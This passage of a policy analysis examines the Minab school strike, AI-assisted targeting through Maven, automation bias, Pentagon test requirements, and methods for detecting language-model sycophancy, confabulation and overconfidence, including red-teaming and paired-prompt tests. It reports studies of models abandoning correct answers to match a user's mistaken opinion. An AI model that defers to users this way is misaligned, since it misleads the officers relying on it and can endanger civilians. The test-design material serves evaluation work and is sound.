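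This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which the alerts existed and commanders bypassed them. Ignoring a correct warning is close to the opposite of automation bias. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a system other than Maven, or if the commanders who saw them were not the staff who relied on Maven. Public reports do not establish which of these happened, or whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this check on the first day of a campaign.

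### Fewer people to catch the mistake

The Pentagon had cut the staff who might have noticed. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026). Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the loss of staff and funding for preventing civilian harm might have left the department in breach of its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the school site before the strike.

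With a full staff, the centre would have had more chances to find the faulty entry, but nobody can say how likely it was to do so and prevent the strike. A US official told NPR (2026) that Central Command had only one person left working on civilian casualty mitigation, but NPR cautioned that it could not call the strike a direct result of the cuts. The entry had gone uncorrected through the years before the cuts, when the centre was fully staffed, and Bryant himself said the no-strike list was well known to be out of date.

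### The number of dead

Estimates range from 108 to 182, partly because Iran shut down the internet on the first day and kept most foreign journalists out. The Associated Press reports the hospital's count, early state media figures and the findings of Airwars, a London group that identified victims from open sources. EconoTimes reports the figure from a UN fact-finding mission. The last row of the table comes from a July letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, published by the U.S. Senate (2026).

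| Who supplies the figure | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount | Not given |
| Iranian state media, next day | About 150 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, later | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, as cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168, with 157 named | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
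| US senators, citing reports | At least 175 | About 120 |

The best-supported death toll for Minab is probably between 157 and 168. Airwars identified the victims in its count by name, but the UN figures match that count so exactly that the two may not be independent. The total of 182 may come from mistaking 168 total deaths for 168 dead children, since Airwars could identify only 123 children among the dead. The figure of at least 175 was circulating in March, months before Airwars finished identifying the victims.

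### What the inquiries have found

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said both could have gone ahead at once, and that Central Command had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran may therefore not have seen the lessons.

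The general who led the separate investigation reportedly submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon has not published it. Most of what the public knows about its findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises their account as a chain of outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The officials had inside knowledge but may also have had reasons to stress one cause over another. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to AI.

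The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections. No later official findings appear to be public.

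### AI, data or command

Early speculation blamed AI, and particularly Claude. In March, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had made the error. According to the article, the compound was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, and analysts had missed or failed to record changes that a web search would have revealed. It added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information. But the article relied partly on former officials describing how the military usually selects targets, and it appeared six months before Bloomberg's account of what staff had expected from Maven.

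Crootof also thinks that outdated data probably led to the strike, but blames the Pentagon's decision-making process. Crootof argues that AI magnifies old errors by letting people engage more targets faster, and that institutions could design their processes to prevent these errors if they wanted to. The Pentagon began doing so in 2022 and then dropped the effort. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, likewise told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

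In October another retired general, David Petraeus, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. The software could still have contributed to the error, because automation bias affects the decisions that humans make.

Correcting the database entry would almost certainly have saved the school, and a commander who acted on the warnings probably would have saved it too. A more capable target recommender would not have helped if it read the same entry and had no way to check it. These counterfactuals suggest that the failure lay more in data and command than in a faulty AI output.

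AI could still have made the other failures more likely. Staff are less likely to look closely at any one site when they build a list in minutes or expect the software to check the data. But speed did not make checking impossible. The Decoder reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each target with a recent image, the whole list would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. If the compound had been on the list for years, someone could have made that comparison long before the war.

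### Central Command's changes

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. It also worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information, which could include a school's website.

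These changes add a function that some staff had wrongly assumed Maven already had. They should help, but they also give people a better reason to treat a missing alert as clearance.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets rest on outdated records. If the check flags 16 of them and also 10% of the 980 sound targets, staff will see 98 false alarms, and only 14% of all flags will point to an outdated record. Commanders who bypassed warnings in February to save time would have a stronger excuse to do it again. Central Command could reduce this risk by requiring a named officer to record the reason for dismissing each flag.

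Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from one target list but nobody updates its database entry, the school can appear again on the next list.

### Whether sycophancy played a part

No public record of these three cases shows sycophancy. It could not have occurred in the Vincennes or Patriot cases, because neither system contained a language model. For Minab, it is not known whether anyone consulted a language model about the school. The Decoder describes Claude as embedded in Maven and suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder may be crediting Claude with the output of the whole platform.

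The strike can also be explained without sycophancy. If Claude had summarised the database entry accurately, it would have described the site as a Guard facility regardless of what the officer reading it believed.

The military may not always record whether or how AI contributed to a strike. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Airwars recounts, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The Pentagon eventually admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty.

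To detect sycophancy, an investigator would need much more than a note that someone used AI and a log of the final decision. In the case of the officer and the walled compound, the investigator would also need these records:

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| The complete prompt, including earlier messages, standing instructions, retrieved files and any stored user profile | Whether the model had received the officer's opinion |
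| The officer's assessment before he consulted the model | Whether he changed his mind or the model matched his view |
| The full reply, the exact model version and its settings | Whether the answer changes when the opinion is removed |
| The source documents he opened, with times | Whether he checked the answer before acting |
| Recommendations he rejected as well as those he accepted | How his reliance compared with the model's accuracy |

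With the first three, the investigator could rerun the prompt with and without the officer's opinion. If the model answered "command post" in 45 of 50 runs with the opinion and in 15 of 50 without it, the opinion clearly made that answer more likely, though the officer might have had good grounds for the opinion.

Interviews are a poor substitute for these records, because an officer may forget that he labeled the compound a command post before the model did.

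The rerun also requires the same model, which for Minab is the version of Claude that Maven used in February, with the settings and files it had at the time. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven with other models, so investigators could run the test only if someone kept that version and its records.

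## Official testing requirements and what has been done under them

Testing before fielding should find faults that rerunning a prompt after a strike can at best explain. The Pentagon divides this testing among several organisations. The division is fairly clear for a missile or an aircraft, but fewer testing requirements seem to apply to a chatbot bought as a service.

### Who tests a system before fielding

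The developer tests the system first, working with the program office that is buying it. This stage, called developmental testing, covers components, the integration of hardware and software, and compliance with the contract, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). For a language model in Maven, testers might measure how accurately the model summarises a fixed set of reports.

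An agency of the service that will use the system, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, then runs an operational test with ordinary users in realistic conditions. In such a test, the officer who suspects a command post would write his own prompts, so his opinion could affect the model's answers.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office in the Pentagon, oversees these tests for the programs on its list and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. CBS News reports that Congress created the office in 1983 because it was concerned that the Pentagon lacked a clear, independent view of how weapons performed in real-world conditions. Program offices and the companies that build their systems want those systems to pass.

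The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance on testing AI, supplies testing software and has run a few experiments itself. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes an arrangement in which CDAO sets policy for the responsible use of AI and the services and defense agencies carry it out. But CDAO is also responsible for speeding up adoption, and it runs Maven, so it may be promoting the same systems it advises others on how to test.

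On 13 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Its programs were to continue "uninterrupted", according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's new website named only two officials and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. An outsider would therefore have trouble finding out whom to ask about how the department tested the model now in Maven.

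### What is binding, and what a chatbot has to pass

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, is the main binding text on operational testing of AI. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Federal law also bars a major weapon program from full production until it has completed operational testing. CDAO's frameworks and the department's test guidebooks are advisory, and program managers can adapt them.

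The manual's title is broad enough to include a chatbot, but officials describe a different approval process for language models, the authority to operate, in which an official accepts the security risk of running software on a military network. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, the final product of a team that studied generative AI for the department, recommended provisional authorisations for language models across the main cloud providers. It also proposed that CDAO maintain a dashboard where commands could see which models already had permission.

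An authority to operate mainly covers risks such as leaks and intrusions, so a model could obtain one even if it called every suspected building a command post.

There is no public evidence that Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok underwent an operational test before they were added to GenAI.mil. The lack of a test may not matter much for travel forms, but a security approval covers the software whatever people ask it, so an officer can move from a travel form to a draft plan without another check.

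Vincent reports that the department's leaders have ordered Maven converted into a program of record, a formal program with its own place in the budget. This probably makes operational testing more likely, but a test of the whole platform could be out of date as soon as a contractor replaced the language model inside it.

Some weapons also bypass the usual checkpoints through the "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined route for fielding new equipment faster. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

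A commercial chatbot does not appear to be subject to the same testing requirements as a major weapon, though the difference is smaller for weapons bought quickly.

### The four frameworks of 2024

In May 2024, CDAO released four frameworks to help testers plan. The middle column of the table is based on CDAO's summary (2024), and the right-hand column shows how each framework applies to the walled compound.

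| Framework | What testers examine | What they might learn about the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Data, algorithms, resilience, changes in performance over time | Whether the model identifies the building correctly from a fixed set of reports |
| Systems integration | Functionality, reliability, compatibility, security | Whether the model receives the latest record of the site |
| Human-systems integration | Users' trust and mental workload, transparency | Whether officers accept a wrong "command post" |
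| Operational | Effectiveness, suitability and survivability in real-world conditions | How often a working staff nominates a telephone exchange |

CDAO's summary does not mention sycophancy, confabulation, calibration or automation bias. It mentions reducing bias, but only in the model and its data. Its advice to understand users' trust comes closest to addressing automation bias. A tester could follow that advice with a questionnaire, but the warning-banner experiment showed that people can report less trust in a chatbot and still be swayed by it.

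The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer because it lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test. Calibrated trust means trusting a system as much as its reliability justifies, which is nearly the same as appropriate reliance. Measuring it requires recording how often the system was right, and how often people followed it when it was right and when it was wrong.

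Testers could apply all four frameworks well and still miss sycophancy. A team testing the model would probably use neutral questions, which are easier to score, so it would never give the model a mistaken opinion. A team studying the users might show every officer the same prepared answers to make the results comparable, but then the model couldn't react to an officer's mistaken opinion. To detect sycophancy, testers would have to let officers type their own questions to a live model about sites whose function the testers already know.

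### Task Force Lima and the Scale AI contract

The deputy defense secretary set up Task Force Lima within CDAO in August 2023 to develop, evaluate and monitor generative AI, particularly language models. The task force's published summary reviews policy and early pilot projects but gives no error rates for any model. It lists hallucinations, security weaknesses, a lack of explainability and "limited test and evaluation techniques" as current technical problems. It concludes that leaders should deploy the technology only where it is well suited, and that users should understand its limits before relying on it in applications critical to safety or security.

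The task force recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects and closing the task force itself. It passed the job of monitoring new test methods to CDAO, in coordination with DOT&E, which lost most of its civilian posts within about six months.

In February 2024 CDAO also gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a way to test language models for military use. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* describes the plan. Department insiders would help write prompts and reference answers, and several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one from a competent person in the military. Scale AI would keep these prompts and answers out of the models' training data and use them to score existing and new models. One intended use was organising the findings of after-action reports. Eventually, models were to alert officials when they went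 outside the subjects they had been tested on.

This could have produced a good test of confabulation, because reviewers who know the subject can spot an invented fact. It would reveal sycophancy only if some prompts were given both with and without a user's mistaken opinion. Reviewers who shared a commander's assumption could also mark down a model that questioned it. The company's results do not appear to be public.

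### Two hundred clinicians and analysts look for faults

In January 2025, CDAO announced the results of a red-teaming exercise it ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, in which participants deliberately tried to make language models fail. More than 200 military clinicians and health analysts volunteered to test three well-known models on summarising clinical notes and answering requests for medical advice, using realistic scenarios with fictional patients. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*.

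A defense spokesperson said some of the biases concerned patients' demographics but gave few other details. Nobody outside the department can therefore tell how many of the 800 findings were invented facts or cases of a model agreeing with a mistaken doctor.

The total is also hard to interpret without the number of conversations, since 800 faults would be much more alarming in 2,000 conversations than in 80,000. The organisers masked the models' names to prevent bias, and the department declined to name them afterwards, so a hospital could not use the results to choose between them.

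The exercise used the right kind of people. A clinician can recognise a dangerous dose that an engineer would miss, just as an intelligence analyst could recognise an implausible radio intercept. But these clinicians were there to look for faults, and during a shift they might accept an answer they would have reported in the exercise. To learn how often that happens, CDAO would have had to record the clinicians' decisions as well as the models' mistakes.

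CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future products, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department to run similar exercises. An intelligence headquarters could adapt the method cheaply, using closed cases instead of fictional patients.

### The study of testing for acquisition

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities under contract to the department, has looked at how officials should test a language model before buying it. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, surveyed academic research and industry practice. They tested no models themselves. Their advice depends on how much the buyer can see and how often it can test:

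| Purchase | What testers can see | When they can test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model built in-house | Training data, code and weights | Throughout development and use | Finding links in financial records |
| Existing model tuned in-house | Only the material used for tuning | Periodically | Filling in internal documents |
| Finished commercial product | Only what the model produces | Once, before purchase | Search drones that take text commands |

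As with the finished product, the developer holds the weights of the ChatGPT and Grok versions on GenAI.mil, but contractors keep changing these versions, so a single acceptance test suits them poorly. The tuned model's owner retrains it every six months, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend comparing its accuracy after each retraining. It would make sense to do the same for Maven whenever its language model changes.

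The official testing requirements name hallucination and calibration as parts of reliability. Testers should check whether a model gives consistent facts in reply to the same or similar prompts, and whether its confidence matches its performance. The requirements do not name sycophancy or automation bias. They do mention a model's tendency to "align itself with users' requests", which is close to sycophancy, but they treat it as a privacy risk because an attacker could exploit it to extract secrets.

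One of their proposed tests also measures whether a model goes along with a mistaken user, although they do not seem to have intended it for this. An operator orders a search drone to "fly through the debris", and the tester checks whether the model avoids turning this into a command. The equivalent for a military staff would be an order to plan a strike on "the command post by the river" when the site is a telephone exchange.

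The public benchmarks that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list are much further from staff work. They include judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering common-sense questions and solving school mathematics problems. The researchers warn that such benchmarks barely reflect what a model will meet in operations, and that average scores hide particular weaknesses. They found many studies that tested models alone, but a significant gap in research on whole systems and on models already in use.

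The same centre, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, had earlier worked on software for running such tests. Its *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes a framework that researchers tried on two kinds of AI, one for radio signals and one for language. They concluded that the framework could speed up the development of test methods, but this is not a test result for a fielded model.

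### Fewer people to do the checking

In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and promised to "improve the lethality, readiness, and efficiency of our Armed Forces", according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

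Some of the positions have since been restored. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. (The 89 may leave out vacancies, which would explain why it is lower than 126.) The land warfare team, which would presumably cover a brigade headquarters, recovered less than the cyber team. It went from 19 positions to 4 and then to 5, while the cyber team went from 10 to 5 and then to 9.

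DOT&E also dropped many programs from its oversight list, which fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. By GAO's figures, the office had about three programs per position before the cuts and just under four in January 2026. The increase was small partly because the office was overseeing fewer programs. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some outside their expertise.

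The cuts also removed nearly all of the office's senior civilians. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that these officials had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. A junior tester who thinks a system agrees too readily with a general who favours it may struggle to be heard.

CDAO has also been short of staff. Its Responsible AI Division, which was tasked with building trust in AI through testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO's October report, cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

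The department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its members were busy with a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems in those months that collaboration could have helped solve. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

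GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said they had not identified operational risks. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the report, adds that the Marine Corps could not get the department's responsible-AI tools on classified networks and that an Air Force respondent complained that companies revealed too little about their models.

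GAO cautions that ten projects cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February. The respondents also answered in summer 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

An earlier review by the Department of War Office of Inspector General found that CDAO still needed to act on its AI strategy and policy. The inspectors reviewed only those documents and left CDAO's buying and development of AI for a possible later evaluation.

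### The case for fielding quickly

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy directing the department to become an "AI first" fighting force on a wartime footing. According to GAO, the strategy set new timelines for development and required officials to measure how new AI affects military missions. It also made the "objectivity" of models a primary criterion for buying them. Officials could use that criterion against sycophancy, since an objective model given the same evidence should assess a building the same way whatever answer the user hopes for.

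Officials have several reasons to deploy models quickly. Rivals are investing heavily in military AI. Commercial models change so fast that one may be obsolete before a test cycle designed for hardware ends. Task Force Lima argued that pilot programs let units discover unforeseen problems and uses. It also noted that people without an approved chatbot may paste sensitive material into a public one, so withholding a tool until it is thoroughly tested also has risks.

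Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting deputy head, said that the department's reorganisation, which brought its innovation offices under one official, had created an opportunity "to move much more quickly" (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). Jin (2025) proposes an AI assurance process that would let the department field useful systems quickly without overlooking critical risks.

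GAO, which audits the department, also favours part of this approach. In a review of the department's test policy, it recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' views throughout. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

Learning in use works when users find out about their mistakes. The finance office will soon tell an employee about a false date on a travel form, but an officer who wrongly nominates a telephone exchange as a target may never learn of the error. The argument for deploying models quickly is therefore much stronger for administration than for target identification, where the department would have to create the feedback itself by testing officers on closed cases or sending someone to check a sample of sites.

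GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of AI purchases by federal agencies, found that agencies needed to start collecting and applying what they had learned. Task Force Lima's approach to collecting lessons was to put testers in its pilot projects, which depends on having testers available.

### Britain, NATO and the 2023 declaration

Britain's main text is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. Unlike CDAO's frameworks, it is mandatory within the ministry, and it covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. A chatbot for British staff officers is therefore formally subject to a firmer testing requirement than a chatbot for American ones, but that does not show that anyone has done the tests.

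In 2021, NATO allies adopted principles of responsible AI use that call for testing throughout a system's life, within explicit and well-defined uses. A general chatbot does not fit this requirement well, because its users decide what to use it for. The principle on bias covers unintended bias in AI applications and their data, not officers trusting a machine too much.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It calls on endorsing states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It separately calls for rigorous testing, but it does not ask states to measure how often their officers follow wrong advice.

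A state could therefore meet the provision on automation bias with a training course, although such training did not reduce omission errors in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

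## What tests before fielding can detect and what they miss

Fixed question sets, paired prompts and red-teaming examine only what the model writes. They are easy to repeat and can measure how often a model gives wrong advice, but not how often officers follow it, so they cannot detect automation bias. Human-machine team tests and operational exercises can detect it because officers make decisions in them, but they take a lot of the officers' time.

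### Fixed question sets

A fixed question set is a list of prompts whose answers the testers already know. It is the best test for confabulation and overconfidence, since testers can compare each claim with the source documents and each stated confidence percentage with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. Running the set several times also exposes inconsistent answers.

Grading the answers takes most of the effort. "When did a patrol last visit the compound?" has one right answer, but a summary of 40 reports has many acceptable versions. DefenseScoop (2024) gives the example of a model that writes five replies, all factually accurate, that differ in meaning because their sentences are structured differently. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to grade the answers, or at least check the software that does. For *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, four people labelled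 48 replies without seeing the automated grader's labels. The grader agreed with their majority label slightly more closely than they agreed with one another.

A set of neutral questions won't detect sycophancy. It also won't detect a false record in the unit's files, because the model can summarise that record perfectly. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) acknowledged that its test framework had conflated a language model with the system built around it, and called for work on testing the model separately. A headquarters would want test results for both the model and the system, since a model that interprets documents well is of little use if the system retrieves a 2016 survey and misses last week's patrol report.

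### Paired prompts

Paired prompts, with and without the user's opinion, are the cheapest way to detect sycophancy, but the results depend heavily on how the user disagrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven frontier models for verdicts on moral vignettes, then had the user either state the opposite opinion or merely dispute the answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated an opinion than when the testers deleted the user's line, but a dispute added less than 5 points. For Haiku 4.5, a stated opinion added 13 points and a dispute added 22. A buyer who tested only by disputing answers could therefore pick the model that a commander's stated opinion sways most. *PARROT* mentions a similar problem in an older benchmark, whose four tests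 of sycophancy correlated with one another at less than 0.3.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on factual questions, with the user's opinion included in the prompt and worded in 21 ways. Accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when the prompt was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong. Citing an unnamed expert caused the next largest drop, 16 points. Intelligence staffs habitually write "we assess", so a military test should include opinions stated with "we". But part of the 29-point drop may not be sycophancy, because the literal answer to "What do we think?" is the opinion the user has just stated. A tester could avoid this problem by ending the prompt with "What do you assess?"

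Studies disagree on whether models defer more to users who claim rank or expertise. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in more often to supposed physicians, but Seo and colleagues found that claims of expertise or authority changed accuracy by at most 2 points compared with other wordings of the same opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise found that a user's claimed level of expertise changed no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4 points. Adding "I am the division commander" to some test prompts takes little effort, so testers may as well check whether it changes a model's answers.

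Testers also need sites that are hard to classify. In Huang and Zhang's study, a stated opinion moved Sonnet 5's answers by 25.5 points across all 240 vignettes, but by 91.7 points on the ten where its own answers were most evenly split. Staff are most likely to consult a model about disputed sites, so a test built on obvious command posts and telephone exchanges would understate the problem.

Test prompts should copy the fielded interface exactly, because their format can change the results. When *Are You Sure You're Sure?* moved an instruction about the reply's format from the user's objection to the original question, one small model abandoned right answers 19 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. Huang and Zhang found that pressure pushed answers to yes-or-no questions toward "no."

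Testers can check for sycophancy about a plan even when there is no agreed right answer. They tell the model in one session that the commander prefers the northern route and in another that he prefers the southern one. A model that endorses his preferred route both times is sycophantic, though the test does not show which route is better. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* used this method on everyday topics. When prompted to act as a casual friend, the model it tested agreed with 100% of one side's opinions about tea and coffee and 95% of the other's. On the shape of the earth, the model always agreed with one side and never with the other.

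Tests with paired prompts miss sycophancy toward opinions that reach the model in ways the testers did not reproduce, such as through a stored profile or last week's report. They also don't show whether an officer would act on the flattering answer.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming finds faults that nobody thought to test for in a question set. An analyst might discover that the model treats a cancelled report as current. But it takes expert time, and a two-day exercise with 20 analysts uses 40 analyst-days.

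If red-teamers tried 1,000 prompts that resembled ordinary work, a fault affecting one prompt in 500 would have an 86% chance of appearing at least once. They may find it sooner if they look for faults deliberately, but a fault that appears only with one dialect or one type of sensor report may never come up. Because red-teamers choose unusual prompts, their count of faults does not give an error rate. Testers can measure the rate by turning each discovery into a batch of fixed questions or paired prompts.

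A red-teamer can also pretend to hold a mistaken opinion and see whether the model adopts it. But he knows the opinion is wrong, so testers can learn little from his reaction about how an officer who believes it would react.

### Team tests and exercises

Testers could model a human-machine team test on the West Point experiment, in which people could revise an answer after receiving advice. The analysis did not treat each person's ten answers as independent. This design measures commission errors. It can also measure algorithm aversion if testers count rejections of correct advice only among people whose first answer was wrong.

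Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors. A staff version of the test could do so by leaving an important line, such as the one about civilian engineers, out of some summaries and logging whether the officer opens the original report. It would miss any kind of omission that the testers did not think to include.

An operational exercise puts the same officers in a working headquarters. The definition of operational testing in a CDAO briefing (2024) includes realistic adversaries, which could mean an enemy who plants false signals. Exercises can expose problems in how people and systems interact, such as a clerk pasting the commander's suspicion into every prompt, but they yield few decisions. If a week-long exercise produces 40 target nominations and no errors, the true error rate could still be 7%.

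Monitoring after fielding extends testing to real prompts and real pressure. It requires staff to audit a sample of the model's answers, and they can find errors only in answers that someone can check.

| Failure | Most suitable test | Main cost | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Fixed questions with source documents | Experts to write and grade answers | False records, unfamiliar kinds of question |
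| Overconfidence | Fixed questions with stated confidence | Many cases with known answers | Confidence that readers infer from fluent prose |
| Sycophancy | Paired prompts | Sites whose function somebody has confirmed | Opinions hidden in files, the officer's response |
| Commission errors | Team test with some wrong advice | Dozens of officers per group | Habits that form over months |
| Omission errors | Team test with incomplete summaries | Dozens of officers, logs of documents opened | Omissions nobody thought to plant |
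| Algorithm aversion | Team test with right advice | Officers who start out wrong | Reluctance that appears only when lives are at stake |
| Officer and model share a mistake | Team test with a live model | Cases that mislead officers at first | Real mistakes that nobody later discovers |
| Unforeseen faults | Red-teaming, then exercises and monitoring | Expert time, audits | Rare faults, faults with no visible consequence |

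### A test plan for a model that summarises intelligence

Chandrasekaran and colleagues call current practice immature in areas that include deciding how much testing is enough. The statistics for simple failure rates, however, are well established. For example, a division headquarters might want a model to summarise reports about suspected sites. Testers would count a summary as a failure if it contained a claim the reports do not support or omitted a line that would change the assessment.

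Testers draw 300 bundles of reports at random from the past year's work and have the model summarise each one once. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%, so if the testers see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

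An analyst who needs half an hour to check a summary against its reports would need 150 hours to check 300 summaries and 1,500 hours, or about nine months of work, to check 3,000. A model that is only moderately good is also unlikely to get through a test with no failures. If it fails on three of 300 summaries, the observed failure rate is 1%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 2.6%.

The trials must be independent. Ten summaries of each of 30 bundles would not count as 300 independent trials, because a bundle that leads to an error in one summary will probably lead to errors in others.

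Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on the number of users. A staff that reads 20 summaries a day would receive at most one faulty summary every five days on average. Graham reported 2 million weekly GenAI.mil users. If each asked for one summary in a week, even a 0.1% failure rate would mean 2,000 faulty summaries that week.

To test for sycophancy, the testers gather 200 sites that troops or inspectors later confirmed to be either command posts or telephone exchanges. They ask the model a neutral question about each site, and it answers 160 correctly. Then they repeat the neutral question as a control, ask it with the officer suggesting the wrong function, and ask it with the officer suggesting the right one. The numbers in this table are invented.

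| Second prompt | Model was right at first (160 sites) | Model was wrong at first (40 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question again | 8 become wrong | 4 become right |
| Officer suggests the wrong function | 32 become wrong | 2 become right |
| Officer suggests the right function | 3 become wrong | 26 become right |

Testers score the model by counting the answers that change to match the stated opinion. Seo and colleagues define the sycophancy rate as the share of initially right answers that turn wrong when the user suggests a wrong one. Here it is 32 of 160, or 20%. When the testers only repeated the question, 8 of the 160 (5%) turned wrong, so the opinion accounts for about 15 percentage points. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that turn right when the user suggests the right one. Here it is 26 of 40, or 65%, of which 55 points are due to the opinion.

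A single flip rate for the 400 prompts that contained an opinion would be 16%, or 63 changes, but it would combine 28 improvements with 35 new errors. Huang and Zhang found the same ambiguity in real models on arithmetic problems, where one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

The most dangerous cases are those where the officer and the model start with the same mistake. In the table, the model recovered in only 2 of 40 such cases. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting a wrong suggestion but no better at recovering from their own errors, so buying a larger model may not help with shared mistakes.

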